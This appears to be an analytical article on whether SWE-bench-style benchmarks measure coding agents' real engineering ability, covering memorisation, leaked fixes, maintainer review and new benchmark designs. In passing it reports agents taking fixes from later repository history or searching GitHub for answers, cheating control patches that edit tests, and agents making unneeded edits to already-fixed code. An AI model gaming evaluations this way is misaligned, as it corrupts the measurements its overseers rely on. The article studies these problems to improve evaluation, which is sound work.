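On `django-11451` and `django-11099`, the model's five answers for each were identical. It began writing the patch without any analysis and finished in about five seconds. The patches fitted the code and passed the tests although the model had not seen the repository, so it must have remembered the surrounding lines. It may not have needed to remember the fixes, since both issues include a suggested fix.

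In OpenAI's study, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code from the task `astropy-13236`. In Song's study, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about the same task and wrote patches that differed from each other and from the human fix. Song concludes that the earlier sign of contamination was a false alarm. However, the two studies used different versions of Claude, and nine tasks are too few to show how often such false alarms occur.

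### Disguising the code

To measure the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues made familiar projects look unfamiliar. They changed each Verified task in four ways:

1. A language model reworded the issue.
2. Software renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, which holds the results of a database query, might become `LedgerSuite`.
3. Software changed the order of functions and classes within the affected files.
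4. A language model rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same, bug included.

The software translated the agent's commands and its finished patch back into the original names, so the usual tests could grade the result.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
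| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming lowered scores the most. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and didn't lower the scores of the two GPT models, so the agents were not relying much on its exact wording.

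The agents needed more steps on the disguised tasks, and over 80% of the extra steps went into navigating the code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but produced the same patch. This looks more like losing familiarity with Django than losing the memory of a particular fix. Experienced Django developers also benefit from knowing the code, and most people would not call that cheating.

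The disguise might also make the code harder for anyone to understand, since the name `LedgerSuite` suggests database queries less clearly than `QuerySet` does. Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise does not in itself make tasks harder. But the model lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it.

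Other researchers have changed the tasks instead of the names. Their benchmark, MaxxBench, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Overfitting to the original tasks would produce such a drop, but so would changes that made the tasks harder.

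### When the answer is in the task

The text of a task can leak the answer even if the model hasn't memorized it. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues compared the human fixes for SWE-bench tasks with the patches an early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, had used to solve them. According to the thesis version of *SWE-Bench+*, which slightly revises their figures, the issue report or its comments gave away the fix for 33.47% of these patches. Another 24.70% were suspect because the tests were weak. Removing both groups lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 4.58%.

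The agent does not see the comments, so answers there could not have helped it. The 33.47% includes answers in either the issue or the comments, so if any fixes appeared only in comments, the share of patches with a leaked answer the agent could use must be lower.

The 33.47% is also a share of only the tasks the agent solved. An issue that contains the fix is easier to solve, so leaks are probably more common among solved tasks than in the full benchmark. The reduced score of 4.58% is also too pessimistic, because it counts those tasks as unsolved when the agent might have solved some of them without the hint.

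Some agents have also taken fixes from the repository's history, which still contained later commits. Builders can prevent this by deleting the history. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did so for 284 new tasks from Scale AI. The tasks cover answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Agents still had internet access, and on four of 210 attempts an agent searched for files on GitHub. All four attempts failed. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues also prevent agents from looking up answers, but they acknowledge that this does not stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training.

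### Copyleft licences and private code

To try to avoid contamination, SWE-Bench Pro uses public projects with copyleft licences, which AI companies might leave out of their training data. When OpenAI used its 15-turn questioning to test models on Pro tasks, it found fewer and less serious cases of contamination than in Verified, and no model recited a complete fix.

The licences may have helped, but there are at least two other explanations. First, Pro's fixes are much longer, and a model is less likely to reproduce a long fix in full, even if it appeared just as often in its training data. Raghavendra and colleagues report that the refactoring changes in SWE Atlas have over twice as many lines as Pro's fixes and 30 times as many as Verified's, which would make a typical Pro fix up to about 15 times as long as a Verified one. Second, Pro was only about five months old when OpenAI published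 its results, so its tasks had had less time to spread through papers, datasets and online discussions.

Private code is safer, but it becomes less safe with each test of a commercial model, because the test sends some of the code to the company that runs the model. The benchmark's owner must then trust that company not to train on the code.

### Leaving out the tasks a model remembers

A company can also look for tasks its model has memorised and exclude them. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its main scores.

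The value of a screen depends on what it counts as a sign that a model has seen the answer. A screen that looks for patches matching the human fix will flag many tasks with short, obvious fixes, which a model could write without having seen them. Removing these tasks makes the benchmark harder. The screen will also miss cases like `django-14725`, where the model has memorized one name and writes the rest itself. If each company removes the tasks that its own model has memorized, the companies will report scores on different sets of tasks. To keep the scores comparable, they would all have to remove every task that any of the models has memorized.

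*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter sign of memorisation. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a test, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, along with the official answers. These weren't in the prompt, so they must have come from training. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent Chinese model, reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems this way, and in one case it even reproduced a spelling mistake.

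The researchers then marked every reproduced item as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving the model from first to last of four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted score is deliberately harsh, because a model could have solved some of those items without remembering them. None of the benchmarks consists of pull-request tasks, where the answer is a patch to a large codebase and a model may remember only part of the patch.

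### Comparing solutions with the human fix

Raghavendra and colleagues looked for memorisation in the agents' finished work. The refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas come from merged pull requests, so the human solutions are public, although experts wrote new problem statements. For each solution that passed, the researchers compared the lines it added with those the human patch added. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of lines that appear in both patches divided by the number that appear in either:

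J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical patches score 1, and patches with no lines in common score 0. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, which have many more good answers, the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were between 0.08 and 0.11.

Raghavendra and colleagues take the refactoring figures to mean that the agents share a third to a half of their lines with the human patch. The true overlap is probably larger. If two patches each add 100 lines and share 68, they contain 132 distinct lines in total, so their similarity is 68 / 132, or about 0.51. For patches of equal length, a similarity of 0.51 therefore means that about two thirds of the lines match, and 0.35 means about half.

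Even so, a large overlap here does not prove that a model memorised the patch. Refactoring often moves existing code unchanged, and 64% of the tasks specify the new code's interface, so a model can write a similar patch without having seen the original. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that memorisation would produce a cluster of patches with a similarity near 1, but they publish only averages, which can hide a few memorised patches. They accept that their check cannot rule out contamination.

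The method would be even less informative on Verified. Many fixes there are only a few lines long, and two programmers who independently fix the same simple bug will often write the same line.

### Why are scores lower on newer tasks?

SWE-bench-Live uses only issues created since January 2024, because a model cannot have memorised a fix that did not exist when its training ended. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, using the same settings. The agent resolved 43.20% of the tasks in Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. The researchers suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench.

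The two sets of tasks differ in human review as well as age. OpenAI's reviewers had removed unclear issues and unfair tests from Verified, while SWE-bench-Live had no human review. This difference alone could account for much of the gap. GPT-4o's best score was twice as high on Verified as on the original SWE-bench, even though Verified is a subset of the original, with tasks from the same projects and years.

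The newer fixes are also larger. The median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines in two files, compared with about 15 lines in one function in SWE-bench. Larger fixes are harder for the agent, which resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files or over 100 lines. It solved none that needed changes to seven or more files.

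The difference in projects explains little of the gap. SWE-bench-Live includes 216 tasks from eight of SWE-bench's projects, and the agent resolved 22.96% of these, compared with 18.89% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of overfitting to familiar projects, particularly since those projects are larger and should be harder. But with so few tasks from those projects, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

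The dates of the issues are some evidence against a strong effect of memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could include many of the fixes from 2024 but not those from spring 2025. If having seen a fix helped much, the agent should have done better on the older issues, but its resolve rate varied only modestly from quarter to quarter, with no clear trend. Perhaps models remember little of a fix that was on GitHub for a few months before training, and more of one that people have copied into datasets and discussed for years. In that case, SWE-bench-Live's early tasks would become less reliable as people copy and discuss them.

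A fairer test would compare old and new issues from the same projects, matched by the size of the fix and screened by people in the same way. It would also include several models whose training ended at different times. If newer tasks are simply harder, all the models' scores should start to fall on issues from about the same date, whereas if the scores depend on memorized answers, each model's score should drop on issues from after its own training cut-off.

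## Does passing show that an agent can do real engineering work?

Even if the tests are fair and the model has never seen the fix, a pass shows only that the code behaves as the tests require. Maintainers also want code that is easy to read and update, and programmers do much besides fixing reported issues. METR had maintainers review agents' patches. Even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human work, the merge rate was a little over half the test pass rate.

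### METR's maintainer study

For the study, published in March 2026, METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had written the patches. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be the failed patches that METR used to look for work the tests had wrongly rejected.

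The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the time of each issue. They did not know who or what had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The projects' automated checks do not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because they had not been told to write proper ones.

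METR included 47 of the original human fixes among the patches that maintainers reviewed. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, although their projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%, or about 32% after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap between the two rates at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

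That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. By the usual formula, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, since these are already in their projects. If that made them more lenient toward those fixes, the adjusted gap is too large.

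The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so the variation could reflect differences in the projects' standards or in the reviewers' own.

Small objections do not explain the gap. METR also asked how far each patch had come towards being mergeable and counted those rated above 80%. About 85% of the human fixes met this lower standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

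### Why did the maintainers reject patches that passed?

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue properly or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were poorly written in ways that tests of behaviour cannot detect. For instance, some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to resolve the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did.

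Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates. If that continued, test scores would overstate agents' usefulness more each year. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the result depends on which models and projects are included. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

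METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to models from late 2026.

Some evidence on newer models comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers and graded partly on code quality. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% overall and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

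Live projects also merge agents' work less often than human work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one comparison of agent and human pull requests within the same popular repositories, and another in which pull requests made with Claude Code did worse than human ones from the same authors and projects. But merge rates in live projects are a poor measure of quality, because many of the rejected pull requests were duplicates or had reviewers who stopped responding. The maintainers in METR's study were paid to reach a verdict on every patch, so neither problem affects the study's results.

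### Larger changes

The human fixes in METR's sample change about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, from August 2025, METR used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. Most came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library for numerical work, and the rest from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or incorrect documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not fully complete the task.

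The two studies are not directly comparable, because the earlier one counted missing tests and documentation against the agent and did not use maintainers as reviewers. But larger changes usually need new tests and documentation, and an agent working on a benchmark of small fixes rarely has reason to write either.

A patch that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four patches that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These were rough estimates by people who had not written the original code. The tasks came from a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, so saving time on writing code does not necessarily save time overall.

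### Knowing when to leave the code alone

Every SWE-bench task has a test that fails until somebody changes the code. An agent can therefore get a perfect score without checking whether a change is needed. Maintainers often have to check, because some reports describe bugs that another pull request has already fixed.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the human fix had already been applied. The agent received the original issue, a working installation and the project's history, with the fix as the latest commit. The right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, though the agent could add tests or edit documentation and comments.

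The five models in the test changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Memorising the human fix doesn't help here, because the code already contains it.

The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two models correctly left the fixed code alone, and their resolve rates on the ordinary versions of the tasks with the same instructions.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6: left fixed code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6: resolve rate | GPT-5.4 mini: left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: resolve rate |
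|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| "Please edit the codebase" | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

The resolve rates barely measure this skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resolve rates vary by no more than 2.5 points, while the other figure varies by 24. A developer who chose GPT-5.4 mini's instructions by resolve rate would pick the ones that lead it to edit working code most often, although the differences between its resolve rates could be due to chance.

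Agents often changed the code even after noticing that the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone about equally often with the last two sets of instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of cases), but it left the code alone 15 percentage points more often when told that changing nothing was acceptable. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect the cause is training on tasks that nearly always require a change.

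The instructions that worked best when the code was already fixed did badly when it was only partly fixed. In another 150 tasks, the researchers started from a faulty patch written by a weaker model, so the code still needed changes. Given only the issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Telling them to change nothing if the issue was gone raised these figures to 81% and 94%. The agents were apparently poor at judging whether a fix was complete, and the instructions mainly changed whether they erred by editing fixed code or by leaving faulty code alone.

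The 35% to 65% includes every change to the code, even harmless ones, which still take up a reviewer's time. According to a model that classified Claude Sonnet 4.6's work, 47% of the runs with unneeded edits included one that had no effect on how the program behaves.

### What do people ask coding agents to do?

JetBrains has records of how programmers use the agent built into its code editors. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) had a language model sort about 14,000 user messages from 4,782 sessions into 16 types. They sorted the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro the same way.

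| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Messages from JetBrains users |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

The last row includes planning, reviewing code, refactoring, running commands and diagnosing faults without fixing them. In sessions with at least three messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% were questions about how the project's own code works.

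The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it is between individual messages and whole tasks. A user fixing one bug might ask how a function works, request the fix and then tell the agent to run the tests, which counts as three types of request. An agent working alone on a SWE-bench task also reads code and runs tests, without being asked. And about half of the sessions contain only one message, like a benchmark task.

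The labels are uncertain too. Three models agreed on 76% of them on average, and nobody has checked their accuracy against human labels. The mix of requests also depends on the product, so a benchmark that matched JetBrains users would not match everyone. In SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations with coding agents, planning and running commands are the most common requests in longer sessions.

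Users also write much less than people who file GitHub issues. The first message in a JetBrains session averages 31 words, whereas the median SWE-bench problem statement has 140. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 718 opening requests from SWE-chat. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a detail such as a link. Only 7% of the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and Pro are that bare.

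To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues shortened 381 tasks from the two benchmarks and rewrote them in a casual style. All seven models scored lower, by 6.4 points on average. The casual style made little difference. For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce the bug had no measurable effect, but removing the description of the correct behaviour lowered scores by 8 points.

Some of that loss may come from the tests, which still require the behaviour described in the full issue. Shortening the issue can therefore make a fair task underspecified. A real user might accept a different solution or answer a question from the agent, but neither is possible here.

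Slinko and colleagues split the instructions for 700 of Pro's 731 public tasks into three messages, keeping all the information, and gave the agent one message at a time. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but did not move resolve rates consistently in either direction across four models. Resolve rates therefore don't reflect the added cost, which matters to a company paying for an agent.

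In another version, they added 454 questions about how the projects' code works, and the models answered 70% to 83% of them correctly. They ran no significance tests on these results. All the messages were also written in advance, so the pilot does not show how well agents respond to a user who objects to their work.

Most of the missing kinds of work are hard to grade automatically. A test can check whether a function returns the right value, but Slinko and colleagues say it is unclear how to check a plan or a code review without a person. Even benchmarks built from real conversations often include only tasks that require a code change that tests can grade. *REAP* (2026) uses developers' exact requests to a coding assistant, but each task still needs tests and a code change that the developers kept. According to the research group Epoch AI, Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, includes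 code understanding, planning and code review. However, outsiders cannot inspect those tasks.

### Can a narrow test still rank models?

A benchmark can be useful for choosing a model even if it doesn't resemble the whole job. *ai coding benchmarks* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, argues that benchmark scores measure how a model performs under tight constraints, and that people misread them as predictions of a developer's productivity. It also argues that SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking, where every model uses the same simple scaffold, is a reasonable sign of a model's coding ability.

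The scaffold can change a score by far more than the ten points seen with GPT-4o. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 submissions to SWE-bench's leaderboards. On Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 30 points. The top thirty submissions are within 9 points of each other.

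The rankings can identify a much weaker agent but provide little evidence of which leading agent is best. Liu and colleagues compared each of Verified's top thirty submissions with the one ranked just below it, task by task, and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 such differences were significant.

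There is little evidence on whether passing predicts results on other work. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the seven models ranked in much the same order when the requests were shorter. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first and the bottom three kept their places, but MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. This is an easy check, though, because only the wording of the requests changed, not the code or tests.

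Rankings can differ much more when the tasks change. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks in which agents make existing software faster. Their rankings of eight submissions had a correlation of only 0.45 and differed on which submission was better in nine of the 28 pairs. Applying one benchmark's scoring rule to the other's results raised the correlation to 0.76, so much of the difference came from how the benchmarks combine results. If rankings from two tests of the same skill can differ this much, a ranking based on bug fixes is unlikely to be a precise guide to planning or code review.

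Epoch AI has compared benchmark results with models' performance on work from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same average score, 65%. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering benchmarks, by 167 to 164 on Epoch's scale. A month after the October study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a 17-point difference between those models' successors, though they were roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Little of this office work is software engineering, so it is only indirect evidence about SWE-bench.

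METR's maintainer study allows a more direct comparison because it has two verdicts on the same patches. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
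| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' judgments, but GPT-5 drops from second place on the tests to a tie for last with the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks are of similar length, and differences of a few minutes between the maintainers' figures could easily be chance. GPT-5's drop is still consistent with the maintainers' complaints about its code quality, which did not affect its test score.

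## What is lost when tasks are refreshed, rewritten or written from scratch?

Benchmark builders have several ways to deal with unfair tests and memorised answers, and each has drawbacks. The table compares six of them with the original SWE-bench method, which uses old, public pull requests largely unchanged.

| Design choice | Realism | Contamination | Label quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only recent pull requests | Similar: the changes still come from real projects, though agents now write some of them | Lower at first: the fix is newer than the model's training data, but later models may learn it | Often lower: people have less time to review the tasks |
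| Remove every doubtful task | Lower: small fixes with clear issues survive most often | Unchanged: the remaining fixes are just as public | Higher: reviewers catch many unfair tests |
| Add detail to the prompt | Lower: users seldom specify function names or exact messages | Similar: the fix is still public, and the added text can give part of it away | Higher: the agent no longer has to guess what the tests require |
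| Keep the tasks private | Unchanged: secrecy does not alter the work | Lower: web crawlers cannot reach the tasks, though model companies receive them during testing | Uncertain: outsiders cannot look for faults |
| Write new tasks | Mixed: engineers can ask for larger changes, but they choose them with models in mind | Lower: there is no public fix to memorise or look up | Potentially higher: the author can write tests that allow for several solutions, but may still overlook some |
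| Give short requests and fit the tests to each solution | Higher: the agent has to make design decisions, as an engineer would | Unchanged: the fix is public if it comes from a public pull request | Mixed: the tests can allow for different designs, but a model may write them badly |

### Who wrote the recent pull requests?

There is little time to review fresh tasks. Strong agents have also attempted them fewer times, and some faults are found only through those attempts. Dan and colleagues flagged 200 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They had missed 39 of these when comparing the instructions, tests and human fixes, and found them only by studying agents' failed runs.

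Recent pull requests are also less likely to be human work. Milanese and colleagues found traces of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in 16% (18,375) of the merged Java pull requests they studied. They chose repositories with at least ten pull requests with and ten without these traces, so the share across GitHub may differ. They also cite Robbes and colleagues, who found signs of agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 active repositories by February 2026.

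The usual selection rules may favour pull requests that agents took part in. Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high if an agent had taken part. In a repository where 59% of human pull requests change tests, about 71% of agent pull requests would. Agents also added new tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted old ones less often. New tests are the most likely source of fail-to-pass tests, so agents' work could make up a larger share of the finished tasks than of the merged pull requests. Requiring a linked issue might have the opposite effect, if people who use agents open an issue first less often.

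When an agent writes the gold patch, it may misread the issue and then write tests that enforce its misreading, and if the pull request was merged quickly, nobody may have noticed. The tests may also favour related models. If Claude wrote the fix and named a new function, a later Claude model may be more likely than a rival model to choose the same name. No published study appears to have measured this effect.

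Builders cannot reliably exclude agents' work, because they can recognise it only by traces such as a bot account, a branch name or a co-author credit. A programmer who pastes in an agent's code may leave no such trace. Milanese and colleagues therefore describe their comparison group as primarily, not exclusively, human-authored. A builder who needs human solutions has to use older pull requests, which are more likely to be in models' training data, or ask people to write new solutions.

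### Clear tasks tend to be small

*One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, classifies 87.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes and 86.2% as changes to a single file. In SWE-Bench Pro, by the same method, 47.3% are bug fixes and 59.2% need changes across several modules. When OpenAI filtered the original SWE-bench to create Verified, it removed longer tasks more often. This explains only part of the difference, because most of the original tasks were already small. Epoch AI calls Verified a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions.

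SWE-Bench Pro has larger tasks but relies on detailed prompts to keep its tests fair. One prompt, which asks the agent to separate publishers' names from their locations in Open Library's records, is 5,888 characters long and mentions about 32 names from the code. It specifies which function should do the splitting, what it should return for empty input, and what to do if an entry contains two colons. An engineer given the original problem would have to find most of these cases and decide how to handle them.

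Dan and colleagues tried to reduce this loss when they repaired Pro. Under their rule, the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the human fix produces it. In a task from the email service Tutanota, for example, they replaced instructions to update a particular block of code with a description of only the error the program must raise. They discarded tasks whose tests checked the way the human author happened to write the code, because stating that requirement would give the solution away.

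### ExpertCrowd-SWE: new changes to real projects

A benchmark can avoid inherited tests altogether by asking engineers to write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 change requests written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Each engineer picks a recent commit of a project they know well, writes a request, solves it and designs the grading. They may not reuse a bug that someone has already fixed in public, and they may not use AI for the idea or the reference solution. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The median request has 148 words, about the same as in SWE-bench, but the median solution changes 471 lines.

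Each task has a list of criteria, with weights that add up to 1, so an agent can earn partial credit. Two further rules cover faults that a maintainer would not accept:

- A **blocker** is an essential criterion. Failing it limits the score to a set maximum, such as 0.60.
- A **gate** is a condition such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. Failing it reduces the score to zero.

If cᵢ is the score on criterion i, wᵢ its weight and κ the maximum after a failed blocker, the score is:

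- Σ wᵢcᵢ if the agent passes every blocker and gate
- the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and κ if it fails a blocker
- 0 if it fails a gate

An agent that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker with a maximum of 0.60 therefore scores 0.60.

Before releasing a task, the builders check that the reference solution scores 1 and that both the unchanged code and a change that only adds a comment score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches, which the grader must classify correctly. For 30 tasks, these include patches that cheat, for instance by editing the tests. For 35 tasks, they include a valid alternative solution that must pass, which directly checks whether the tests are too strict. The other 65 tasks lack this check, as does SWE-bench.

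Seven models each attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%. These scores average partial credit, so they are not comparable with SWE-bench's resolve rates. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and Astra in 23.4%.

The gap between the top two is not statistically significant. The 95% range for the difference runs from 1.4 points in Astra's favour to 9.7 points in Opus 5.5's. The gap also depends on how the researchers treated unfinished work. They discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and never with Astra. If those 27 runs had counted as zeros, and their replacements were typical of the model, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 63.7%, the same as Astra. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since some of the discarded runs might have earned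 partial credit.

Choosing the final 100 tasks because leading models found them hard creates another risk, since a task can be hard because its grader is wrong. OpenAI found serious faults in most of the Verified tasks that o3 often failed. On ExpertCrowd-SWE's hardest task, which involves a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The similar scores could mean that every model can do the same small part of the task, or that the grader rejects work it should accept. A senior engineer checked every task before release, but an independent audit of the graders is still only planned.

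One rule can also have a large effect on scores. In a task from Asynq, a library for running background jobs, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present the zeros as a gate catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. They don't describe the behaviour, so readers can't judge whether it deserved a zero.

### Senior SWE-Bench: real pull requests, new tests

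Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) keeps real pull requests but replaces both the instructions and the tests. Its 100 tasks come from 12 projects and use only changes made in February 2026 or later. Some tasks combine several pull requests, such as five that together built one feature. Snorkel AI prefers pull requests from people with at least 100 commits in the project because it wants an expert's solution as the reference, but this doesn't exclude experts who used a coding agent.

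The instructions read like a message from a colleague. One 549-character bug report, about a service that copies data from a PostgreSQL database, contains no names from the code. It describes a backlog that grows for hours until someone restarts the service, and the agent has to find out why. Snorkel AI shows this message beside the Open Library prompt to advertise its own approach. The two describe different tasks, but their styles clearly differ.

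Short instructions make it hard to write tests in advance. In one task, the agent must change Harbor, a program for testing AI agents, so that it can run a task in several steps. In the human author's version, Harbor recognises such a task by a folder named `steps`. An agent could reasonably call the folder `phases`, but its work would then fail a fixed test that looks for `steps`.

Senior SWE-Bench handles new features as follows:

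1. An expert writes a recipe for testing the requested behaviour, without fixing details such as the folder's name.
2. The agent under test submits its patch.
3. A second agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the recipe and the patch and writes tests that fit the patch.
4. A model reviews the tests and can ask for changes, or discard the attempt if the tests are invalid. This happens less than 5% of the time.
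5. The finished tests run like any others, with no model involved.

Ordinary tests written in advance still check behaviour that should stay the same, such as whether Harbor can run its existing single-step tasks.

The builders allow a test to check three kinds of requirement. The first is anything the instructions ask for. The second is an established practice in the project that affects how the code works, such as using its existing login system. The third is a general practice with no defensible alternative, such as limiting how much data a request can return when there could be 20 million items. Engineers can disagree about whether an alternative is defensible, so the third kind could include requirements that the agent could not have predicted.

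The agent that writes the tests is another source of error. Snorkel AI runs it three times on the reference solution and three times on unchanged code, and rejects the task if any verdict is wrong. But an agent that wrongly rejected correct solutions one time in ten would still pass all three runs on the reference solution 73% of the time. A solution with an unfamiliar design is harder to test than the one the expert had in mind when writing the recipe. Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, acknowledges that subtle assumptions in the tests can still cause correct solutions to fail. A test might assume a particular web address for a new feature.

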